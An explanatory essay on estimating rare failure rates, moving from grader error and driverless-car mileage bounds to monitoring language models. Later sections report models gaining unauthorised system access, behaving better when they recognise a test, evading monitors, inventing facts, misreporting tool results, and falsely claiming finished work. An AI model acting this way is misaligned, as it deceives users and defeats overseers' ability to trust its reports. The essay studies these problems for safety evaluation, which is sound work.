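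The tester has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labelled, and these estimates are often the weakest part of the calculation. If the 1% false-positive rate comes from one mistake in 100 acceptable answers, its Clopper–Pearson interval runs from almost 0% to 5.4%. Including this uncertainty raises the standard error of the corrected failure rate from 0.91 to 1.43 points. Labelling 1,000 acceptable answers instead of 100 would reduce it to 0.97. When the behaviour is rare, checking many acceptable answers is therefore more useful than measuring the sensitivity precisely.

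*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The paper accounted for uncertainty in these error rates by redrawing them 10,000 times when computing its final intervals. But a safety grader with the same error rates would be of little use for measuring a failure rate near 2%. At a true rate of 2%, it would flag 4.9% of answers, and most of those flags would be wrong. If it flagged only 2%, correcting for its errors would give a negative failure rate.

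Grader errors also make it harder to compare models. If the grader has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, true failure rates of 1% and 2% appear as 1.9% and 2.8%. The gap is slightly smaller and the noise is larger, so the comparison needs about 4,500 prompts per model instead of 2,300.

The correction also becomes unstable when the grader can barely tell failures from acceptable answers, because the denominator is then close to zero, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). According to the same paper, using one calibration for several models assumes that the grader makes the same errors on all of them. That assumption might fail for a new model that phrases its refusals differently. To show that the failure rate is below some limit, a developer can use the test from *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which has a threshold that allows for the uncertainty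 in the grader's error rates.

A calibration also applies to only one grader with one set of instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring variation from the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology. The problem gets worse as the test grows, because extra answers reduce only the sampling error. In Messing's data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, the simple 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew.

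In a small test, the easiest remedy is for someone to read every flagged answer and remove the false positives. To estimate how many failures the grader missed, the tester also has to read some unflagged answers.

### Errors that more prompts do not reduce

A larger test gives a more precise failure rate for prompts like the ones in the test, which may differ from what users write. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% chose any of their items at random from a defined set of possible tasks. About 39% relied at least partly on easily available data. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles larger ones.

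Suppose half of the developer's 300 prompts ask about drug doses, where the model fails 4% of the time, and the other half ask about topics where it never fails. The test gives a failure rate of 2%. If only 5% of real medical conversations are about doses, the rate in use is 0.2%. A test of 3,000 prompts with the same mix would still give 2%, with a smaller margin of error. The developer can correct this by weighting each topic by its share of real conversations, if the prompts on each topic resemble what users write about it.

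A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. If this hides half of the failures, a model that fails 2% of the time in use will fail 1% of the time in the test. With 3 failures in 300 prompts, the Wilson interval is 0.3% to 2.9%, which includes the true rate of 2%. With 30 failures in 3,000 prompts, the interval narrows to 0.7% to 1.4% and excludes the true rate.

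## Driverless cars and the meaning of a record without failures

When a safety test or a month of monitoring finds no failures, the normal-approximation confidence interval has zero width. It is then more useful to calculate how high the true failure rate could be before a record without failures would be surprising.

If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

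$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = -2.996$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side, because a record with no failures needs no lower limit. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended it to doctors in a 1983 medical journal article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If a drug causes no serious reactions in a trial of 1,500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. At that rate, 2,000 of the first million people to take it would have a serious reaction.

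| Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials without a failure (95% confidence) | Trials without a failure (99% confidence) | True rate that gives a 90% chance of passing the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 460,000 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 46 million | 1 in 280 million |

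A system can meet the required standard and still fail this test. One that fails on average once in 2,000 trials is twice as safe as a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need to be about 28 times as safe as the limit requires.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to safety*. They treated each mile as one trial and used the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the benchmark. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles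 per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

Estimating the death rate precisely takes much longer. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so a margin of 20% at 95% confidence requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing a small improvement is harder still. If driverless cars had a death rate 20% below the human one, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

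| Purpose | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Miles needed at 95% confidence, from Kalra and Paddock. Human rates per 100 million miles are in brackets.*

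Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. Companies would have to find other ways to show that the cars were safe, or gather some of the evidence after the public had started using them.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since taken the second course on a large scale. In June 2026, it reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March (Waymo, 2026). Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars were in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury. These figures count every crash, whoever was at fault.

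EVwire, a trade news site, reports 45 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 306 fewer with airbag deployments and 707 fewer with any injury. The approximate counts below follow from these differences and the percentages.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 48 | 3 | 94% (82% to 99%) |
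| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% (77% to 86%) |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

*Counts calculated from Waymo's percentages and EVwire's differences. The intervals treat the human rates as exact.*

Chance cannot plausibly explain any of these reductions. Even the first, which is based on about three crashes, is clearly large, because human drivers would have had about 48. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 161 million miles for injuries assumed an improvement of only 20%, and a much larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect.

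At the national rate, human drivers would cause only 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles, so a fleet with the same death rate would have a 9% chance of causing none. Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, which are much more common. A large reduction in the combined figure is encouraging, but the reduction in deaths could be much smaller.

How long it takes to show that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers depends on how safe they are. According to EVwire, Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in about July 2026, but 11 billion miles would take more than fifty years. If the cars' true death rate is 80% below the human one, 578 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they are less deadly, and the record could include up to two deaths and still support that conclusion.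 Waymo could reach that distance around the end of 2027.

The target of 275 million miles also comes from a national average that includes motorways and country roads. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, which exclude motorways. If the human death rate where the taxis operate were half the national one, the fleet would need twice as many miles without a death.

### What the bound takes for granted

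The rule of three assumes that every mile carries the same independent chance of failure. Waymo's miles come from several cities, and its latest analysis includes Atlanta for the first time. When the failure rate varies, a record without failures still limits the average rate over the miles driven, but it is weaker evidence about the current rate. Suppose half of the miles came from an older version of the software that happened never to fail. The newer version's rate could then be as high as $6/n$, because only the other half of the record tests it. Miles driven in Phoenix also can't show how the cars handle snow, however many there are.

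The independence of the trials is also doubtful. If a fault causes failures in bursts of five, a system with a given failure rate has only a fifth as many bursts as failures, so it is more likely to get through a test without failing. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from $3/n$ to $15/n$. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which covers driverless cars among other systems, finds that an assessor who doubts independence may, in some cases, be more confident after a few failures than after none. This can happen because a record without failures might mean only that every trial repeated the first one, whereas a failure followed by a long run of successes shows that the outcomes can differ.

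Finally, the bound assumes that every failure is recorded. If observers catch only a share $s$ of failures, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$, so missing half of them doubles it. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but they changed the reporting rules in June 2025, as Waymo (2025) notes in its data release. Such a change can create a level shift in the data. When Waymo's total was 170 million miles, Hawkins, a transport journalist, reported that some safety advocates considered its data incomplete. Deaths and serious injuries are hard to overlook, so incomplete reporting matters more for minor crashes.

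### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

Road deaths are common compared with the failures that some industries must prevent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined requirements for software in critical roles, such as the control of airliners. What prompted the work, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, later recalled, was a demand for fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years for a single computer. Ten thousand computers running constantly would still need 34 years. (At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate is about 270 failures per billion hours.)

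They also worked out how little a clean record predicts. Suppose an assessor has no other information and so starts with a flat prior. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another year without failing. To be 99% confident of a year without failures, the assessor would first need to observe 99 years without any.

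Better statistics cannot remove this limit, because the record does not contain the necessary information. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, including the decline in failures as engineers fix bugs, backup programs written by separate teams, and good engineering practice. They concluded that none of these could close so large a gap. A program might still be safe enough to meet the standard, even if no one can demonstrate it.

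### Starting with some confidence

Engineers simulate a car's behaviour, inspect its design and test its emergency systems before it reaches a public road, so an assessor seldom starts with no information. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) used such evidence to shorten the test. The paper is partly a reply to the problem that Strigini, one of its co-authors, had helped to set out.

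Bayesian methods normally need a complete prior. Nobody can justify one in full detail, and when there are few or no failures the result depends heavily on the prior chosen. Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which needs only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver." They then take the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with that statement would give.

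With no deaths so far, the pessimistic prior is simple. It puts the 90% exactly at the engineering goal, a hundred times safer than a human driver, and no better. It puts the other 10% only just above the human death rate, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. If $p$ is the human rate, $\epsilon$ the goal and $\theta$ the prior confidence, the number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is

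$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% already has odds of 9 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double them, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, almost the same as under the rule of three, and one who starts at 10% needs 476 million.

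Much of the formula's conclusion also comes from the prior, so an assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs no driving at all. In a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), one of the authors defended the approach as more realistic than judging a car by its mileage alone, but acknowledged that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the confidence one can justify beforehand.

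Deaths greatly increase the mileage the method requires. For a fleet with 43 deaths, the number Zhao and colleagues would expect in RAND's 5 billion miles, their method requires 79 billion miles to support the same claim of a 20% improvement. Cars a hundred times safer than human drivers would hardly ever have caused 43 deaths in 5 billion miles, so the deaths undermine the belief that had shortened the test.

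### Miles driven by older software

Waymo's engineers kept changing the software during the years its cars took to drive 220 million miles. If each release reset the count to zero, no version would drive far enough to show that it rarely kills anyone. Each release also keeps much of the last one, and engineers usually change the software to improve it. These are good reasons to count at least some of the old miles.

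The argument against counting miles driven before an update is that the update can introduce a fault the old version did not have, and the earlier miles contain no evidence about that fault. This is a particular worry with machine learning, because retraining can change a system's behaviour in situations the engineers did not mean to affect.

Zhao and colleagues reduce the dispute to one number, the assessor's confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed without a failure.

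| Confidence that the update made the car no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

*For 95% confidence that the new version is no deadlier than human drivers, from Zhao and colleagues.*

A 1% doubt about the update adds 19 million miles to the driving required. If the assessor is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. It needs more, even though the old record is favourable evidence, because the assessor began with 90% confidence in the old version's design. An assessor with equally good direct evidence about the new design could assess it afresh and need only 69 million miles.

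A longer clean record for the old version reduces the mileage needed for the new one, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the old version looks so safe that the new one could be the more dangerous car the assessor fears, and the mileage needed starts to rise again.

Waymo judges whether a release is ready by methods that do not rely on its mileage, and it describes its crash data as "retrospective validation". This is sensible, but it means that confidence in a new release depends on how good those methods are.

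### An incident-free record for a language model

Suppose a developer grades 700,000 conversations from a two-week period and finds no case in which the model gave serious help with a crime. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of about 1 in 233,000 conversations. Heavy use lets the developer collect a sample this large quickly, but if the model handles 100 million conversations a week, there could still be about 430 such cases every week at that bound.

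Missing records are a bigger problem for language models than for cars, because a harmful conversation, unlike a crash, leaves no physical evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told during cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had missed, from other runs with internet access.

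Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The rule of three, applied to all 481 million, would give a bound of about 1 in 160 million for further incidents, but the transcripts were far from equivalent trials. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, and most of the other transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar.

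The share of incidents the search would miss is also uncertain. The search found all four known incidents, but by the same reasoning, a sample that small is consistent with a miss rate of up to 53%, the solution to $(1-p)^4 = 0.05$. The upper limit may be higher, since Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the wider search.

Monitoring can also have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were missing from those chats for eleven months, so the number of requests they blocked there would have been zero whatever people asked. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

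### METR's doubt about the low-risk claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It rates this risk as low, up from very low in February. One supporting claim is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This is like counting miles driven on older software, and it has the same weakness, since the newer version may behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.

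METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already questioned this kind of evidence. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about how sensitive its tests for misalignment were. In October, METR assessed the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it called Anthropic's new report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

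That doubt matters more than the length of the record. Observing a clean record multiplies the odds that a system is safe by

$$\frac{\text{chance of a clean record if it is safe}}{\text{chance of a clean record if it is dangerous}}$$

A dangerous car eventually crashes, so its chance of keeping a clean record shrinks with every mile. A misaligned model might behave well whenever its inputs suggest that it is being watched, or misbehave in ways that the monitors cannot recognise. If such a model had a 50% chance of passing every check, however long the checks went on, a clean record could at most double the odds that the model is aligned. An assessor who was 90% confident of alignment at the start could be no more than 94.7% confident at the end. If the chance of passing were 90%, the limit would be 90.9%. More weeks of observation would help only if they gave the monitors a new chance of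 catching a misaligned model.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

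In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the broader complaint that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even for the coming months. On this view, an outside assessor cannot yet verify a claim of low risk the way an auditor checks accounts.

METR agreed with the low rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model that could not carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims, so this evidence doesn't depend on detecting misbehaviour. But it applies only to models with those limits, so a more capable successor would need a new argument even if its predecessor had never caused an incident.

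## OpenAI's two-week measurement of GPT-5.4 in use

Many kinds of misbehaviour are easy enough to recognise and common enough to count, although a clean record is weak evidence about kinds that monitors cannot recognise. OpenAI counted 20 kinds of behaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with its GPT-5.4 Thinking model from two weeks in March 2026. Williams and colleagues made predictions without seeing these counts, then used the counts to check them. Their paper is mainly about the predictions, but it also contains evidence on how much a deployed model's misbehaviour varies from week to week.

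### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They take real conversations that people had with an older model, pick user messages at random, and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply. For example, if somebody asked GPT-5.2 in January to look up a train time, GPT-5.4 receives the same request, with the same messages before it, and writes its own reply.

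Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add anything important to their list and finalise the grading instructions for each behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking, an older model, follows these instructions to label every reply, and the share it flags is the predicted rate. Once the new model is in use, the researchers run the same grader with the same instructions on its real replies and compare the two rates. A different grader could make the rate appear to jump even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

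In this section, an observation is one graded reply, and rates are per 100,000 replies. Eleven of the 20 behaviours involve content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, including inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned and falsely claiming to have finished a task. To label these, the grader also reads the model's reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see in full.

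Each simulation covers a single reply, so it can't show how users and the new model would adapt to each other over a long conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the predictions.

### Four observation windows

The study uses about 1.3 million conversations with four models. The samples differ greatly in how they divide their effort between weeks and conversations.

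| Model | Dates of the conversations | Weeks | Conversations | Conversations per week | Counting error of one week's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 14 | 200,000 | 14,000 | 19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 4 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 7 | 200,000 | 27,000 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 2 | 700,000 | 350,000 | 4 |

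*Dates and approximate sample sizes from Williams and colleagues. The last column is the standard error per 100,000 for a behaviour with a true rate of 50 per 100,000, if the conversations were spread evenly over the weeks.*

The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 window in advance, from 7 to 21 days after the model's release. This left out the first week, when people trying out a new model may use it in unusual ways. Fixing the dates beforehand also prevented the researchers from choosing the two weeks that best suited their predictions.

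### The rarest new behaviour the sample could reveal

One prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate. To test this, Williams and colleagues needed to know the detectable rate, which is the lowest true rate that a given sample would reveal with a stated probability.

The researchers assumed that their audit would find any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. A behaviour with an expected count of exactly 10 would appear fewer than 10 times in about 46% of samples. The researchers allowed for up to 10 unknown behaviours and accepted a 5% chance that at least one would appear fewer than 10 times. That chance cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is enough to limit each behaviour's chance of appearing fewer than 10 times to 0.5%.

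If $\lambda$ is the number of cases one would expect in the sample, the chance of seeing fewer than 10 is very nearly

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

This falls to 0.005 when $\lambda$ is 20. Twenty expected cases in 700,000 replies is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, or 1 in 35,000.

| Sightings the audit needs | Unknown behaviours allowed for | Expected cases needed | Detectable rate, 700,000 replies | Detectable rate, 200,000 replies |
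|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.24 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 | 10.0 |

*Rates per 100,000 replies, for a total error of 5%. The top row is the rule of three.*

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. How much this rules out depends on the assumption that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least 10 times. Ten cases among 700,000 replies are easy to miss, especially if nobody knows what to look for. Suppose ten new behaviours occur at the detectable rate. The audit would miss at least one of them about 5% of the time if the assumption holds, but about 67% of the time if it overlooks one in ten of the behaviours that appear at least 10 times.

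The evidence for the audit's sensitivity comes from calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release and found that the audit would have detected this behaviour beforehand. Williams and colleagues consider this evidence encouraging but limited, because it covers a single behaviour, and a fairly common one.

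The detectable rate is also an average over the fortnight. If a faulty update caused a behaviour in 30 of every 100,000 replies for one day, the two-week average would be about 2 per 100,000, which is below the detection threshold. A behaviour that began in April would not be in the sample.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, and none 37% of the time. This is roughly the limit for counting a known behaviour, and discovering an unknown one requires seeing more cases.

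### Predicting which way a rate will move

Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is easier than predicting its rate. Williams and colleagues compared their simulations with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before and cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three model releases, 13 of the 27 comparable rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulations got the direction right for 12 of the 13 (92%), and the existing tests for 7 (54%).

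There are only 13 cases, and just four come from GPT-5.4. The researchers made the other nine predictions retrospectively. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the tests predicted no change. The two methods differed in five of the 13 cases, and simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. Across all 27 rates, including those that hardly changed, simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16 times.

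### Predicting the rate itself

According to OpenAI, the median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
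| Misreporting tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

*A selection of the 20 behaviours, per 100,000 replies, from Williams and colleagues.*

The simplest alternative to simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how probable the observed count was under each prediction, and a few common behaviours dominated it. Simulation correctly predicted that misreporting of tools would roughly triple, but its large errors on invented facts and calculator hacking outweighed that success.

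Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes. But this comparison groups the behaviours by how much their rates turned out to change, which a developer can't know before release. It also favours simulation in the first group, because assuming no change is always wrong there by a factor of at least 1.5.

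The researchers registered their predictions before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they found that they had miscalculated the predictions from the older tests and had copied down GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting either mistake made simulation look worse by comparison.

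| Version of the analysis | Better than the previous model's rates | p-value | Better than the older tests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions from before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Predictions of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

*From Williams and colleagues. The p-values are for the difference in average score.*

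The last p-value is below the usual limit of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues write that it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The evidence for an advantage over the older tests is therefore only suggestive. Simulation had a better average score than the previous model's rates only in the April version, and by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

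Chance cannot explain the error on calculator hacking. At the predicted rate, the sample would have contained about 12 cases, but it contained nearly 250. To find the cause, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between the replayed replies and the real ones must have come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, probably because it ran the model through different software from the live product. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

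OpenAI has since changed the simulation substantially. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model in July, reports that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave median errors of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misalignment. The changes made it impossible to fairly check the predictions OpenAI had published for GPT-5.5. A forecaster who keeps improving the method may never build up a long record for any one version.

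### Weekly variation compared with changes of model

Developers often monitor a new model to find out whether it behaves differently from the last one. This can be hard to tell from real use, because how often a single model shows a behaviour also changes over time. Williams and colleagues calculated weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out weeks with less than half the median number of conversations. The median variation within a model's deployment was larger than the change from one model to the next.

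For the most variable behaviours, rates changed more between models than within a single model's deployment. The rate of hateful content, for example, rose from 11 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38 with GPT-5.1, fell to 18 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 39 with GPT-5.4. A sample from a few weeks of each model's use may be enough to reveal a change that large. For a moderately variable behaviour, an assessor who compared one model's second week with another's sixth could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

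Williams and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. While the models were in use, OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives at the start of a conversation) and made other adjustments. Some of the variation within a deployment may therefore come from changes to the product, and some from changes in what people asked. Both belong in a statement of what the product typically did, because ChatGPT users experienced the resulting behaviour either way. But a developer can't use these weekly rates to measure how far users' habits drift.

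Counting error probably contributes too. If the weekly rates came from the samples in the table of windows, each GPT-5 rate is based on about 14,000 conversations. A behaviour with a constant rate of 50 per 100,000 would then appear about 7 times in an average week. Over 14 weeks, the lowest count would typically be about 3 and the highest about 12, a fourfold difference. A comparison between models can use all 200,000 conversations from each, so chance affects it much less. This difference in sample size could explain some of the excess variation within deployments, especially for rare behaviours.

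GPT-5.4 has by far the largest weekly samples, with enough conversations in a single week to measure a rate of 50 per 100,000 to within about 8%. Williams and colleagues left it out of the weekly comparison because the data covered too little of its deployment. Two weeks of data allow only one week-to-week comparison, however precise each week's figure is. The older samples cover enough weeks to show variation, but they contain too few conversations per week to measure that variation well for rare behaviours.

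Two weeks of data give a precise rate for a common behaviour during those weeks. Between 12 and 26 March, the grader flagged GPT-5.4 for misreporting tools in 207 of every 100,000 sampled replies, with a 95% interval of about 196 to 217. An estimate of the model's usual rate that spring must also allow for variation between weeks. If the weekly rate had a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, a figure invented for illustration, the error formula for weeks and conversations would widen the interval to about 120 to 290.

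Observing for longer is not always possible. The GPT-5.1 sample covers four weeks, and the sample for its successor begins two days after it ends. A two-week measurement of GPT-5.1 starting on day 7 would have covered half of those four weeks and left OpenAI only about a week to act on the results before the next model arrived.

Testing two models on the same conversations can avoid the weekly variation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI replayed conversations from GPT-5.5's deployment with both models and compared their simulated replies. Changes in what people ask then affect both models equally, and errors in the simulation should partly cancel. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that misrepresentation of completed work would fall by about 30%. This method is good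 for detecting differences between models, but it doesn't show how either model's rates will change over the following weeks.

### Covering the seasons or matching current use

When researchers replay old conversations, going further back reduces noise but brings in more outdated data, the same trade-off climatologists face. Williams and colleagues chose long windows, which cover more seasonal variation. After seeing how much the rates had moved within each deployment, they concluded that the most recent conversations might have matched current use better.

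That conclusion is reasonable only if the movement was mostly drift. If a rate drifts and tends to stay at its new level, the latest weeks best predict the next ones, but an average of many weeks is more reliable than the latest week if weekly rates scatter around a steady level. The two patterns are hard to distinguish when each weekly rate has a large counting error. Changes to the system prompt are also a weak reason to prefer recent conversations, since a simulation could combine the current prompt with older requests.

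The sample dates are a separate problem. The GPT-5.2 window ran from 11 December to 31 January, which included Christmas and the New Year. It was used to predict behaviour in the second half of March, and the midpoints of the two periods are about ten weeks apart. A long window protects against seasonal swings only if it includes the right season, and this one had no conversations from February or March. A two-week window in late February would have been shorter and closer to the predicted period.

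The age of the conversations did limited harm. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any of the 20 predictions would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by ten weeks of change in people's requests and in the earlier model's replies. The prediction for calculator hacking failed because of the simulation itself, so using conversations from a different period would not have fixed it.

A developer could test which period of data predicts best by making separate predictions from the last week, the last month and the whole of the previous deployment, then scoring them all after release. Trewin did much the same with Australian temperatures. The best period might vary between behaviours, as it did between kinds of weather. Williams and colleagues inferred from the weekly rates that recent data would help, which is weaker evidence than such a test would give.

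OpenAI gave a similar warning about its later forecasts in the GPT-5.5 system card. It noted that its estimates "reflect a particular point in time" and are imperfect because both the traffic and OpenAI's own processing change over time.

### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

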